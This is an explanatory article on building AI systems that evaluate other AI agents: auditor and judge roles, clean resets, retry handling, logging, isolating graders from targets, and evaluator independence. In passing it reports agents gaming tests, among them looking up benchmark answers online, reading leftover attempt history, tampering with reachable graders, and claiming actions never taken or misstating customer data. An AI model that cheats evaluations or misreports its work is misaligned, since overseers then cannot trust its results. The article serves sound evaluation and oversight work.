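# Designing AI systems that evaluate other AI systems: independence, repeatability and framework neutrality

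## What an evaluation agent is and what it is made of

An evaluation agent is an AI system that tests another AI system, usually called the target. It gives the target tasks or holds conversations with it, records what happens and grades the result. Developers run evaluation agents on their own models before release, and government institutes and outside researchers run them to compare models or look for dangerous behaviour.

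Many of the AI systems being evaluated are now agents themselves. An AI agent is a large language model (a program that learns from text and produces text) joined to tools such as a database search or a payment function. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it finishes the job or reaches a limit. *Agent Evaluator*, a design description from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sets out how an evaluator finds or generates test cases for a particular setting, runs them on the agent, and gives the developers feedback such as boundary cases and near-misses. CSIRO acknowledges one weakness, that the quality of the evaluation depends on the test cases.

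### Why fixed questions and answer keys stopped being enough

Tests of earlier language models gave the model one prompt, and a program compared its one response with an answer key. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that automatic comparison is efficient and reproducible, but argues that it assumes a task with a formal right answer and works badly for open-ended tasks.

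Agents are even harder to grade because they work over many turns and change their surroundings, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. An agent may also find a good solution that isn't in the answer key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. One reason was that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs, but these also covered ambiguous tasks and the software around the model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the grading alone.

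Bad runs that receive good marks are harder to notice than good runs that receive bad ones, because people rarely investigate a pass. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs on benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) and searched the run records from four of those benchmarks. Many agents had looked up the answers on the website that hosts the benchmark, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like these that evaluators have to read the record of a run, because a pass or fail result doesn't show the actions that produced it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating.

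### The refund agent and its tester

Consider a customer-service agent for an online shop. It may issue refunds, but only after it has checked the customer's identity.

Real benchmarks contain rules very like this one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop whose policy tells the agent to authenticate every customer at the start of the conversation by finding the account from an email address, or from a name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. The tools do not enforce this rule. For example, the code behind the exchange tool confirms that the order exists, that its status is "delivered" and that the payment method belongs to the account, but it never checks whether the agent authenticated anyone. In the simulated support desk of *trajectory-judge*, an agent can skip a similar check and still issue a refund. Mohammadi (2026) left this gap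 on purpose, on the ground that a real payment system would pay out too.

The shop's agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The scaffold is everything that turns the model into an agent: the prompts (including the refund policy), the tools, and the control loop that feeds tool results back to the model. Developers often build the scaffold with a framework such as LangChain or LlamaIndex, a software library for building agents that determines how prompts, tools and memory are structured. A test score measures the combined performance of the model and its scaffold.

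On the tester's side, the auditor talks to the target and decides what to try next, here by playing the customer. The judge is the model that grades what the target did. The test harness around both is ordinary software that starts runs, resets the environment, enforces limits and stores results. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, pairs an auditor and a judge with a target in this way. The literature uses the word "harness" loosely. Anthropic's guide, for example, calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the testing software an "evaluation harness".

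### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a scenario, such as a customer who wants a refund for a $54 water bottle, has the order number, and will give her email address only if the agent asks for it. The test harness loads a fresh copy of the shop's database and starts the target. The copy must be fresh because anything left over from one run can help the target in the next. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

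The auditor then writes the first message in character, giving the request and the order number. A target that follows the policy asks for the customer's email address to find her account, checks that the order belongs to that account, asks her to confirm the return, and then calls the refund tool. A careless target calls the refund tool as soon as it has the order number. The auditor answers each message as the customer would, and it may add pressure, for example by claiming to be in a hurry, to see whether the target gives way. The harness stops the run when the conversation ends or reaches its turn limit.

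The run produces a trace, which is the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Anthropic separates the two, which matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Similarly, the refund agent can announce a refund that it never issued.

Next the judge receives the trace and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. One criterion might be that the agent confirmed the customer's identity before it called the refund tool. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, preferably with its reasons. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension of the rubric. It also recommends giving judges an explicit "Unknown" option, so that they don't make up a verdict when they lack evidence.

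Finally, the harness stores the result, which should include more than a bare "pass". *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators keep the full logs of both target and judge, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a score alone doesn't show how it was produced. When the maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, corrected its grading, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A score means little without the instrument that produced it, which is the full fixed configuration of scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge, settings and number of runs.

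### Code checks, model judges and people

A grader can be a piece of code, a model or a person, and most serious evaluations of agents mix them.

Code checks compare text, run software tests, inspect a database, or search the trace for a particular tool call. They are fast, cheap and objective, and they give the same answer every time. They are also brittle, and that answer may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues manually checked the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench and found errors in 25 of them, including instructions too vague to lead to one result and expected answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Removing the half of a test that almost no agent passes will always roughly double the score, so the evidence that these tasks were faulty comes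 mainly from the manual check of each one.

Model judges can grade free text and open-ended tasks, and they can apply a criterion such as "explained the decision clearly" that no simple program captures. But they cost more than code, vary from one grading to the next, and should be compared with human graders before anyone trusts them. You et al. write the ordinary model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. If the decisive fact is outside x and C, such as in a database table, the judge cannot obtain it. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes the usual result, "hallucinated correctness", in which a judge infers success from plausible output without evidence that the agent carried out the action. One remedy is to give the judge tools, so that it can query the refund table before it decides. You et al. found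 uneven gains from such judges so far, though on benchmarks that mostly test preferences between answers, where seeking evidence earns little credit.

Human graders remain the standard for calibrating other graders, though they are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Grading agents is even more expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, requires graders to compare runs of hundreds of steps with tens of subgoals. The practical compromise is to have people grade a representative sample and check the model judge against their grades, as the International Network recommends for automated scoring in general.

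### What the refund database can settle

A code check on the database can establish whether a refund exists, its order, amount and payment method, and whether anything else changed. τ-bench grades in roughly this way. Its reward is a product, r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0. Yao and colleagues note that r = 1 may not be sufficient for a good run, since an agent might process a return without the customer's explicit consent.

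The identity rule has the same problem. If the customer is genuine, an agent that verifies identity and one that skips the check leave identical databases. A tester can instead have the auditor play an impostor who cannot supply the right email address, so that any refund is an error and shows up in the database. But the correct outcome is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench with this defect. A test suite therefore needs both genuine customers and impostors.

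Code can also search the trace. Anthropic's example of a refund test requires a call to an identity tool, a call to the refund tool for no more than $100, and a confirmation message, alongside a database check and a model-graded rubric for tone and clarity. In the same guide, Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. A check can follow both pieces of advice by enforcing only the order that the policy requires, which here is identity before refund. In Mohammadi's results, a broader rule that required a set order of tools caught all 50 faults of the type it targeted and flagged none of 100 scripted correct runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

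Beyond that point, a person or a model has to read the conversation to judge, for example, whether the customer proved who she was or the agent "verified" her with the email address from the order record, and whether the agent told her the truth about the policy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, adds a yes-or-no rubric to its database checks in 30 cases where the database alone can't show whether the final response contained what it had to. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, and then passed her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. The benchmark checked that the agent had made the lookup and that the database was unchanged, and gave the agent full marks.

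Cao and colleagues had a model judge read every run of three agents on τ-bench. In 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, depending on the agent and the domain, the judge found at least one violation of policy, of honesty about data or actions, or of the customer's stated wishes. The researchers then read all 131 such runs in the airline domain and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. The violations vary widely in severity, but a misstated baggage rule counts the same as an action that the policy forbids.

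How many errors a judge catches depends heavily on how much of the trace it reads. From 100 correct runs of the support desk, Mohammadi made 300 faulty ones, each with a single inserted error, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Five graders then marked all the runs.

| Grader in Mohammadi's test | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules in code, full trace | 67% | 0% |
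| 14-billion-parameter model, request and final reply only | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, full trace, told to check each step | 86% | 0% |
| Same model and instruction, majority vote of three gradings | 84% | 1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, full trace, told to check each step | 99% | 100% |

The 61% in the second row overstates how well the judge detected faults. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the correct run's, so a judge that read only the reply flagged both equally often and could not tell them apart. The small model in the last row was no more useful, because it flagged nearly everything. The judge in the third row caught all 200 of those faults, but it mostly missed a false promise that Mohammadi had added to the reply, and the coded rules missed it every time. The 100 correct runs are also too few to establish the false alarm rate precisely. Mohammadi calculates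 that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, the share of the judge's flags that pointed to real faults could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

### Independence, repeatability and framework neutrality

The study by Cao and colleagues also raises the question of who should judge. GPT-5 graded the runs of all three agents, including its own, and had the fewest recorded violations. GPT-5 may really have committed the fewest, but the manual review of the 131 cases covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so the review could not show whether the judge had missed more violations by GPT-5 than by the others. Independence means that the evaluator shares nothing with the target that could bias the result, such as a model, instructions or a stake in the outcome. The aim is a verdict that a tester with no connection to the target would also reach.

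Repeatability is how closely results agree when someone applies the same instrument to the same target again. Knowing it helps developers judge whether a different score means the target has changed. If the refund agent passes 90 of 100 tests on Monday and 84 on Tuesday, its developers need to know whether they broke something in between.

Framework neutrality is the ability to test a target without importing its framework or assuming anything about that framework. It allows the same test to run on two agents whose developers used different software. A shop needs this to compare its own refund agent with one from an outside supplier. Open protocols such as A2A (Agent2Agent, for passing tasks between agents) and MCP (Model Context Protocol, for giving agents tools) offer one way to achieve it.

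## How its design differs from that of a production agent

A production agent, such as the shop's refund agent, is an AI agent that does work for users. There is a simple argument against building an evaluation agent the same way, although a team could, since the two kinds of agent have much the same parts (models, prompts, tools and a loop).

Developers usually compare a target's score with last week's score, another agent's score or a required minimum. These comparisons are informative only if differences between scores come from differences between targets, so the tester must stay constant from one score to the next. But developers build production agents to adapt. These agents remember earlier jobs, retry failed calls, switch to a fallback model when the usual one is unavailable, and correct their own mistakes. Each of these features can make an agent behave differently from one day to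 the next, so in a tester, developers have to remove the feature, fix it at one setting, or record every time it acts.

A little algebra makes the problem precise. Let f(T, I) be the average score that target T would get from instrument I over many runs. If both change between Monday and Tuesday, the difference in scores has two parts:

f(T₂, I₂) − f(T₁, I₁) = [f(T₂, I₁) − f(T₁, I₁)] + [f(T₂, I₂) − f(T₂, I₁)]

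The first bracket is the effect of changing the target and the second is the effect of changing the instrument, but the developers see only the total. The refund agent could fall from 90 passes to 84 without any change to the agent, just because the tester remembered which excuses worked on Monday. Keeping the instrument fixed makes the second bracket zero.

When an evaluation setup has to change, evaluators can use the new one to retest models they have already evaluated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR enlarged its task set and moved to Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup.

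The argument applies only to the tester. The target should keep its memory, retries and fallbacks, because a test without them would measure a different agent from the one people use. OpenAI notes that software that preserves state and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup.

Deciding which settings belong to the instrument takes care. *AgentCompass* (2026), an open-source evaluation system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates settings that alter an agent's behaviour from settings such as concurrency (how many runs go on at once), and treats old results as still valid when only concurrency changes. But Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* lists concurrency as something that could influence a score. Anthropic ran one Claude model under different resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark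 of 89 command-line tasks, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits, so resource limits are part of the instrument. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra mostly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within the noise. Beyond that point, the agent could solve tasks with tools that had previously needed more resources than it had.

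### Seven design choices

| Design choice | Production agent | Evaluation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory between runs | Keeps what it has learned about users and past jobs | Starts every run with none, or with the same fixed notes |
| Control flow | The model chooses the next step and when to stop | Code fixes the stages and limits; the auditor chooses its messages |
| Model versions | Whatever works best today, with a fallback | One named version each for auditor and judge, no fallback |
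| Retries | Repeats until something works, out of the user's sight | Few, for infrastructure faults only, all recorded |
| Permissions | Can change live systems | Changes only disposable copies; the target cannot reach the grader |
| Logging | Enough to find faults and send bills | Enough to regrade or repeat any run |
| Cost and speed | Users are waiting, so speed matters | Delay matters little, but repeated runs multiply the cost |

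### Memory and the clean reset

Memory helps a customer-service agent, which can recall that a customer has complained before. But in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on evaluation infrastructure, the engineer leehanchung (2026) describes how one bad episode can become a lasting preference that silently changes later behaviour. In a tester, the same process would make the hundredth run a different test from the first.

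The environment can carry information between runs even when the tester retains nothing. Leftovers can raise scores, as when Claude read the version history of earlier attempts. Anthropic warns that they can also lower scores, because stray files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail for the same reason. Such failures reflect one fault in the environment, so they are not separate pieces of evidence about the target.

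The remedy is to reset the environment before every run. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repair jobs on computer infrastructure, rebuilds the whole system before each attempt, including the fault the agent has to repair. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tool use, runs each task in its own container, an isolated software environment, so that one task cannot modify another's surroundings.

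A reset has to restore more than files. According to leehanchung, a restorable snapshot also needs the conversation, the retrieved memories, the state of the database, the clock, the software versions and any pending jobs. The clock matters to the refund agent if the shop accepts returns for 30 days, because the same order could qualify one week and not the next. If the target has long-term memory, the tester should restore it to a chosen state instead of deleting it. leehanchung suggests running the same task with the memory disabled, clean, stale and polluted, which would also show whether the memory helps.

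The auditor can still use memory within a single run. In Petri, it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the tool's documentation, the target keeps no record of the abandoned branch, while the auditor keeps everything it saw. An auditor could try urgency on the refund agent, roll back, and then try an appeal to sympathy. This memory does not harm comparisons between targets as long as the auditor starts the next run without it.

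### Control flow and separate components

A production agent's model usually decides what to do next. In a tester, it is safer to leave that decision to ordinary code wherever possible. leehanchung separates a "control plane", which selects tasks, settings and graders, from a "data plane", where the agent acts and the software records what happens. If an auditor could also choose how many scenarios to run, or drop those with uninteresting results, two targets would face different tests. Petri leaves some of the control with the model. Its auditor plans the scenario, writes the messages and may end the conversation early, but a turn limit always applies and the judge always grades afterwards.

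Separate components let researchers change one thing at a time. *AgentCompass* keeps the benchmark, the agent's scaffold (which it calls the "harness") and the environment apart, so a researcher can run several scaffolds on a benchmark without rewriting its tasks. Under its common setup, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its officially reported result on one research benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 15 points above its official result on a coding benchmark. *AgentCompass* attributes such gaps to infrastructure choices, possibly including different scaffold versions, but its experiment did not isolate the causes.

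Petri 3.0, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, applies the same principle by splitting the auditor and the target into components that users can change separately. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, the two run as concurrent tasks joined by a channel. The auditor sends commands, such as "add this message" or "roll back", and the target receives them as ordinary events in a conversation. A developer can therefore replace the target and keep the same auditor, or upgrade the auditor and repeat the test on an old target to see how much of the change in score comes from the auditor. The target can also be a custom agent instead of a bare model.

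### Model versions

Companies often send requests through a router, a service that picks a model for each request. Gao and colleagues excluded routers from their test because the choice of model can change without notice, and they recorded the exact version of every model and agent program. They did this for the targets, but the same reason applies to the auditor and the judge. If some runs went to a cheaper model because the judge was overloaded, they would be graded by a different standard. It is better for the tester to leave those runs ungraded and try again later with the same judge.

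Using the same model name does not guarantee that the model behaves the same way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in) or in a compressed form that performs worse. It advises evaluators to check early results against published ones and investigate large discrepancies. A judge that stays the same can still be unfair, because it may consistently favour models from its own family.

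### Retries and the tester's own breakdowns

A production agent serves its users well by hiding errors it can recover from. A customer who wants a refund, for example, doesn't need to know that the first request to the payment system timed out. Symbolica's platform for building agents retries failed requests automatically and shows developers only the errors it cannot recover from.

In a tester, the same habit causes the tester's own faults to be counted as the target's. *Mingbird* (2026) compared agent programs for small models in 288 runs. One program lost eight of its runs when the connection to the model dropped, and its software recorded all eight as completed. *Mingbird* explains that a task that never started and a task done wrong both score zero. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) likewise warns that a failure may reflect a broken harness instead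 of a lack of ability. When Anthropic first ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own computers, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. An error rate that high matters because the top agents on many leaderboards are only a few points apart.

A run therefore needs a third possible result, besides pass and fail, for when the test itself breaks down. *MultiVerse* never scores runs that hit a temporary fault in the model provider, the container or the grader, and marks them for another attempt. It does score failures the agent could have avoided, such as malformed output, a refusal or an exhausted budget. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, makes a similar distinction. Its software may retry a failed connection a limited number of times, but never automatically repeats a consequential action. For example,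 a refund request that seemed to time out may have gone through, so repeating it could pay the customer twice.

Attribution matters because leaving runs unscored can inflate the target's score. Suppose a bug in the refund agent crashes half of all long conversations, and the other half end correctly. The agent scores 50% if crashes count as failures and 100% if they are left out. With up to three retries, it scores about 94%, because only one conversation in sixteen would crash four times in a row. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns of this effect and tells evaluators to check whether the retried runs have different results from the rest. Inspect stores the original error with each retried run. By default, it stops the evaluation at the first error that persists after any retries. Evaluators can instead allow errors in up to a set share of runs, in which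 case Inspect leaves the failed runs unscored and displays a warning.

Some failures can't be clearly attributed to the model or the environment. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight memory limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Anthropic points out that a leaner solution exists and that other models choose it. Evaluators should publish the memory limit because it determines whether the model or the environment is at fault. Time limits raise the same problem. Inspect offers a ["working limit"](UK AISI's *Setting Limits*) that excludes time spent waiting for a busy model provider.

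Evaluators can also report what share of the planned runs have no score. *From Evidence to Action* defines coverage as the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, 2,062 of 2,073 runs received a score, which is 99.47% coverage. The overall success rate would be only about half a percentage point higher if all 11 missing runs had succeeded than if they had all failed. At 80% coverage, that difference would be 20 points.

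An auditor can fail without an error message, for instance by dropping out of character or repeating itself, so Petri's judge grades the audit as well as the target. According to Meridian Labs, the judge's "auditor_failure" score flags runs in which the auditor did not carry out a valid scenario, and "stuck_in_loops" flags repetitive conversations. Meridian Labs advises users to check both before trusting any score for the target.

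### Grading the final state

A target can report a success that it never achieved, so testers inspect the final state of the environment. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) takes this further. An agent must find the most dangerous double failures in a model of an electricity grid. It may run exact calculations on only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of failed lines before it submits a list of 20. A hidden evaluator calculates the severity of every pair itself and gives no credit for convincing text.

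The evaluator also checks whether the agent had grounds for its answer. If O is the true list of the worst cases, D the agent's list and V the set of cases the agent actually calculated, then the share of the worst cases that the agent reported with evidence is

R_evid = |D ∩ V ∩ O| / |O|

The evidence-backed share counts a worst case only if the agent both calculated it and included it in its report, so a correct guess without a calculation earns nothing. The model Command-R calculated about 13% of the worst cases but formally submitted a list in only one of eight trials, so its evidence-backed share was about 2%.

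Command-R's runs also show how test software can distort a result by correcting the agent's mistakes. The model repeatedly wrote the names of grid lines in the wrong format, and the software between the model and the tools converted them, 51 times per trial on average. A production system would do this silently. Mylonas and colleagues allow such repairs when the meaning is clear, but they count each one. They also offer a scoring mode in which the software completes an unsubmitted report for the agent, and they mark every such report. The counts and marks let readers see how much of the work the agent did itself.

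When the tester checks also matters. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last (for example, through a restart), and 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. The three kinds of check cover different sets of tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Still, a tester that checked only whether the service was running again would have missed most of the unfinished work. For the refund agent, a later check could show whether the payment provider accepted the refund or rejected it overnight.

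### Keeping the grader out of the target's reach

A tester needs permission to read the shop's entire database, but it should be able to change only disposable copies, never live accounts. The target should have the permissions its normal job requires, but no access to the rubric, the expected answers, the grading code or the logs.

If target and grader share a workspace in which both can write, the state that the grader inspects may no longer be reliable. Targets have tampered with graders they could reach. A target can also damage a grader by accident, for example by replacing a software package that the grader needs. *AgentCompass* lets the designer of each benchmark choose among three ways of running the scorer:

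- **None:** the scorer checks the answer in memory, without opening any environment. This suits a question with a known answer, but it cannot show what the agent did to a database.
- **Reuse:** the scorer works in the agent's own workspace. It sees everything the agent left behind, including running services, but it has to trust a place that the agent could alter.
- **Fresh:** the scorer works in a clean, isolated environment and brings in only the agent's product, for example by applying its code changes to an untouched copy of the project.

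Fresh is the safest of the three when the agent's product is easy to move. The product can still interfere with the grading, for example if a code change rewrites the tests, so the grader should restore its own test files after the change is applied. Fresh is impractical when the job was to repair a running system, because there is no separate product to carry over. Gao and colleagues face this problem with physical servers. They freeze the environment when the agent's time is up, before handing it to the grader, whose scripts the agent never sees. For the refund agent, the tester can export a copy of the refund table after the run and grade it elsewhere.

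*PowerAgentBench-SS* separates the two sides at the level of the whole benchmark. In its "open" regime, users have the case files and the testing software, which may compute the correct answers on the same machine, but the agent sees only the output of its permitted tools. In the "sealed" regime, someone else can host the scoring, so that the answers, the evaluator's code and the random seeds for generating test cases stay hidden. A third regime, "stress", repeats open or sealed tests with altered scenarios or prompts to measure reliability. The open regime is convenient for development, but its security depends on which tools the agent has. In the published experiments, the agent could only send structured commands and had no obvious way to get the answers, but an agent with full access to the machine might find them. Mylonas and colleagues ran those experiments in the open regime, so they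 provide no evidence on how well the sealed one works.

The same caution applies to an AI system that helps maintain a test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and draft repairs, but deliberately gave them no power to change the benchmark. A human maintainer had to approve each repair. The final release included repairs to only about 57% of the tasks that the agents flagged.

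### Logging, cost and speed

leehanchung lists what each step of a trace should contain at a minimum. The list includes the model and scaffold versions, the tool and its inputs, what came back, the time and cost, the permissions in force, the change to the environment and the grader's result. For inputs and outputs, the list asks only for hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. A hash can show that two inputs differ but not what they contained, so a tester that wants to regrade old runs must store the full text too. This is easier for a tester than for a production agent, because invented customers have no privacy to protect. Inspect also writes a new log file when it retries a failed evaluation, which leaves the evidence of the original failure in place.

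Speed matters less for a tester than for an agent with a customer waiting, but the design choices above are expensive. Gao and colleagues planned 648 runs to give each of 18 configurations three attempts at 12 tasks, and each run needed a newly built environment. A common way to save money is to cache a model's replies and reuse them when the same request is repeated, but in a test, a cached reply can be mistaken for a new observation. Petri's cache therefore keeps separate entries for each branch of a conversation, so that after a rollback the target generates a new reply even if it receives identical messages.

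### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it published best-practice guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. Tests of agents are formally outside the guidance's scope, though the Network states that the practices apply to many of them.

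Its central recommendation on comparability is that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every target, but may vary how they prompt the targets depending on the purpose. They should hold prompts and settings constant to test whether a prompt suits one model better than another, but may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it can do at its best.

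The guidance also recommends that evaluators build tests from interchangeable modules and number every version, with separate digits for major redesigns, small additions and bug fixes. They should start with small runs to find faults before running the full evaluation. If they adjust prompts or settings, they should use different test items from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. To guard against cheating, it recommends switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment and scanning transcripts. It doesn't say which of these practices should come first when an evaluator lacks the resources for all of them.

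### Can a fixed tester follow a flexible target?

A rigid tester cannot follow a flexible target. If the refund agent asks for a photograph of the damaged bottle and the scripted customer has no answer, the evaluator learns little from the rest of the conversation. Evaluators usually solve this by fixing the customer's goal, facts and limits, along with the auditor's model and instructions, and letting the auditor choose its words. Two runs of the same scenario will then differ, which adds variation to the scores. How much freedom to give the auditor depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare known behaviour or discover new failures.

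Identical conditions can also favour one target over another. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performed better on long cybersecurity exercises when its scaffold condensed earlier material to preserve the relevant context, so a standard scaffold without that feature would understate what the model can do. OpenAI recommends a shared, fixed setup for comparisons, and the strongest credible setup for claims about what a system can achieve. Fixed token or time limits can also understate a system's ability. In a UK AISI evaluation that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (units of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds for GPT-5.4, but most of it disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long, because the slower scaffold could do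 the work but had been running out of time. An evaluator who fixes the setup should therefore also test how far the ranking depends on it.

### Fixed tests can be learned, and they decay

A test that never changes can also leak. Its questions may enter a model's training data, an agent may find the answers online, and developers may tune their agent to the test without intending to cheat. Both OpenAI and the International Network recommend private test items. Evaluators can also change the scenarios but keep the method of generating them fixed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* does this with eight variants of one grid that differ in load and supply. A shop could vary the customer, the order and the excuse while keeping the identity rule and the rubric the same. But new scenarios may be easier or harder than the old ones, so part of a change in score could again come from the test.

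Fixed tests become less reliable over time, even when nobody learns them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to cheat it before release, yet within months its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. In 12 of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 16, the instructions did not match the grading. For example, one test required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, but this requirement was not in the instructions.

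The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. The two rankings were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical), but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved up or down by as many as three places. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable mainly helped the agents that could solve hard tasks. The old faults were constant but did not affect every agent equally, so a comparison on the old version was slightly wrong as well as out of date.

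Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should have numbered releases, each with a public record of what changed. The same practice would let the shop revise its refund test without losing its history. The shop can run last month's agent on the new version of the test before comparing it with this month's agent.

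## Independence from the system under test

Independence has an institutional sense, which concerns who controls the test, and a statistical sense, which concerns whether the judge's errors correlate with the target's. A test that lacks either kind can favour the target, even with a fixed instrument, a clean reset and full logs. The people who run it may want a good result, or the judge may be prone to the same mistakes as the target and so miss them. Either problem can occur without the other. An outside organisation with nothing to gain can use a judge built on the target's own model, and a developer can test its own product with a competitor's model as the judge.

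### Who runs the test and who pays for it

Software engineers defined institutional independence long before language models existed. When a software error could kill people, customers often have a second team check the developers' work, a practice called independent verification and validation. The US National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, which examines the practice in NASA's Space Shuttle programme, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

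Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development, form their own understanding of the system and use their own tools. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation that decides what to test, how and when to test it, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence requires that someone outside the development team controls the budget, so that nobody can divert the money or use it to pressure the checkers.

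Some arrangements have all three kinds of independence. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write software and another check it. Other arrangements have only some. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, which made it managerially independent of the Shuttle programme, but the programme partly funded its work on the Shuttle. The National Academies call the weakest form "embedded", where the checkers report to the same managers as the developers and share their checklists and meetings.

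In the US Air Force's experience, the farther the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Outsiders also need access to confidential material, and under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the checkers set out their access rights in the project plan.

The same applies to AI. Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a supplier, who includes a favourable test report. The supplier chose the scenarios, the rubric and the pass mark. An outside tester could choose its own, but if the supplier is paying, the tester may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards against such pressure at the leading AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, standard terms would stop companies from shopping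 for a lenient auditor, and people who move between AI companies and auditors would face a cooling-off period. It also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they know the problem at first hand but also have an interest in more auditing.

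Most outside assessments still rely on publicly available information and products, and Brundage and colleagues say that standards for how companies should work with assessors are at an early stage. Companies that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, with the strictest for fields such as health and defence.

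### The transfer of Petri

An evaluation tool can have some kinds of independence without others, as Petri shows. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI relies heavily on it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The stated aim was to keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

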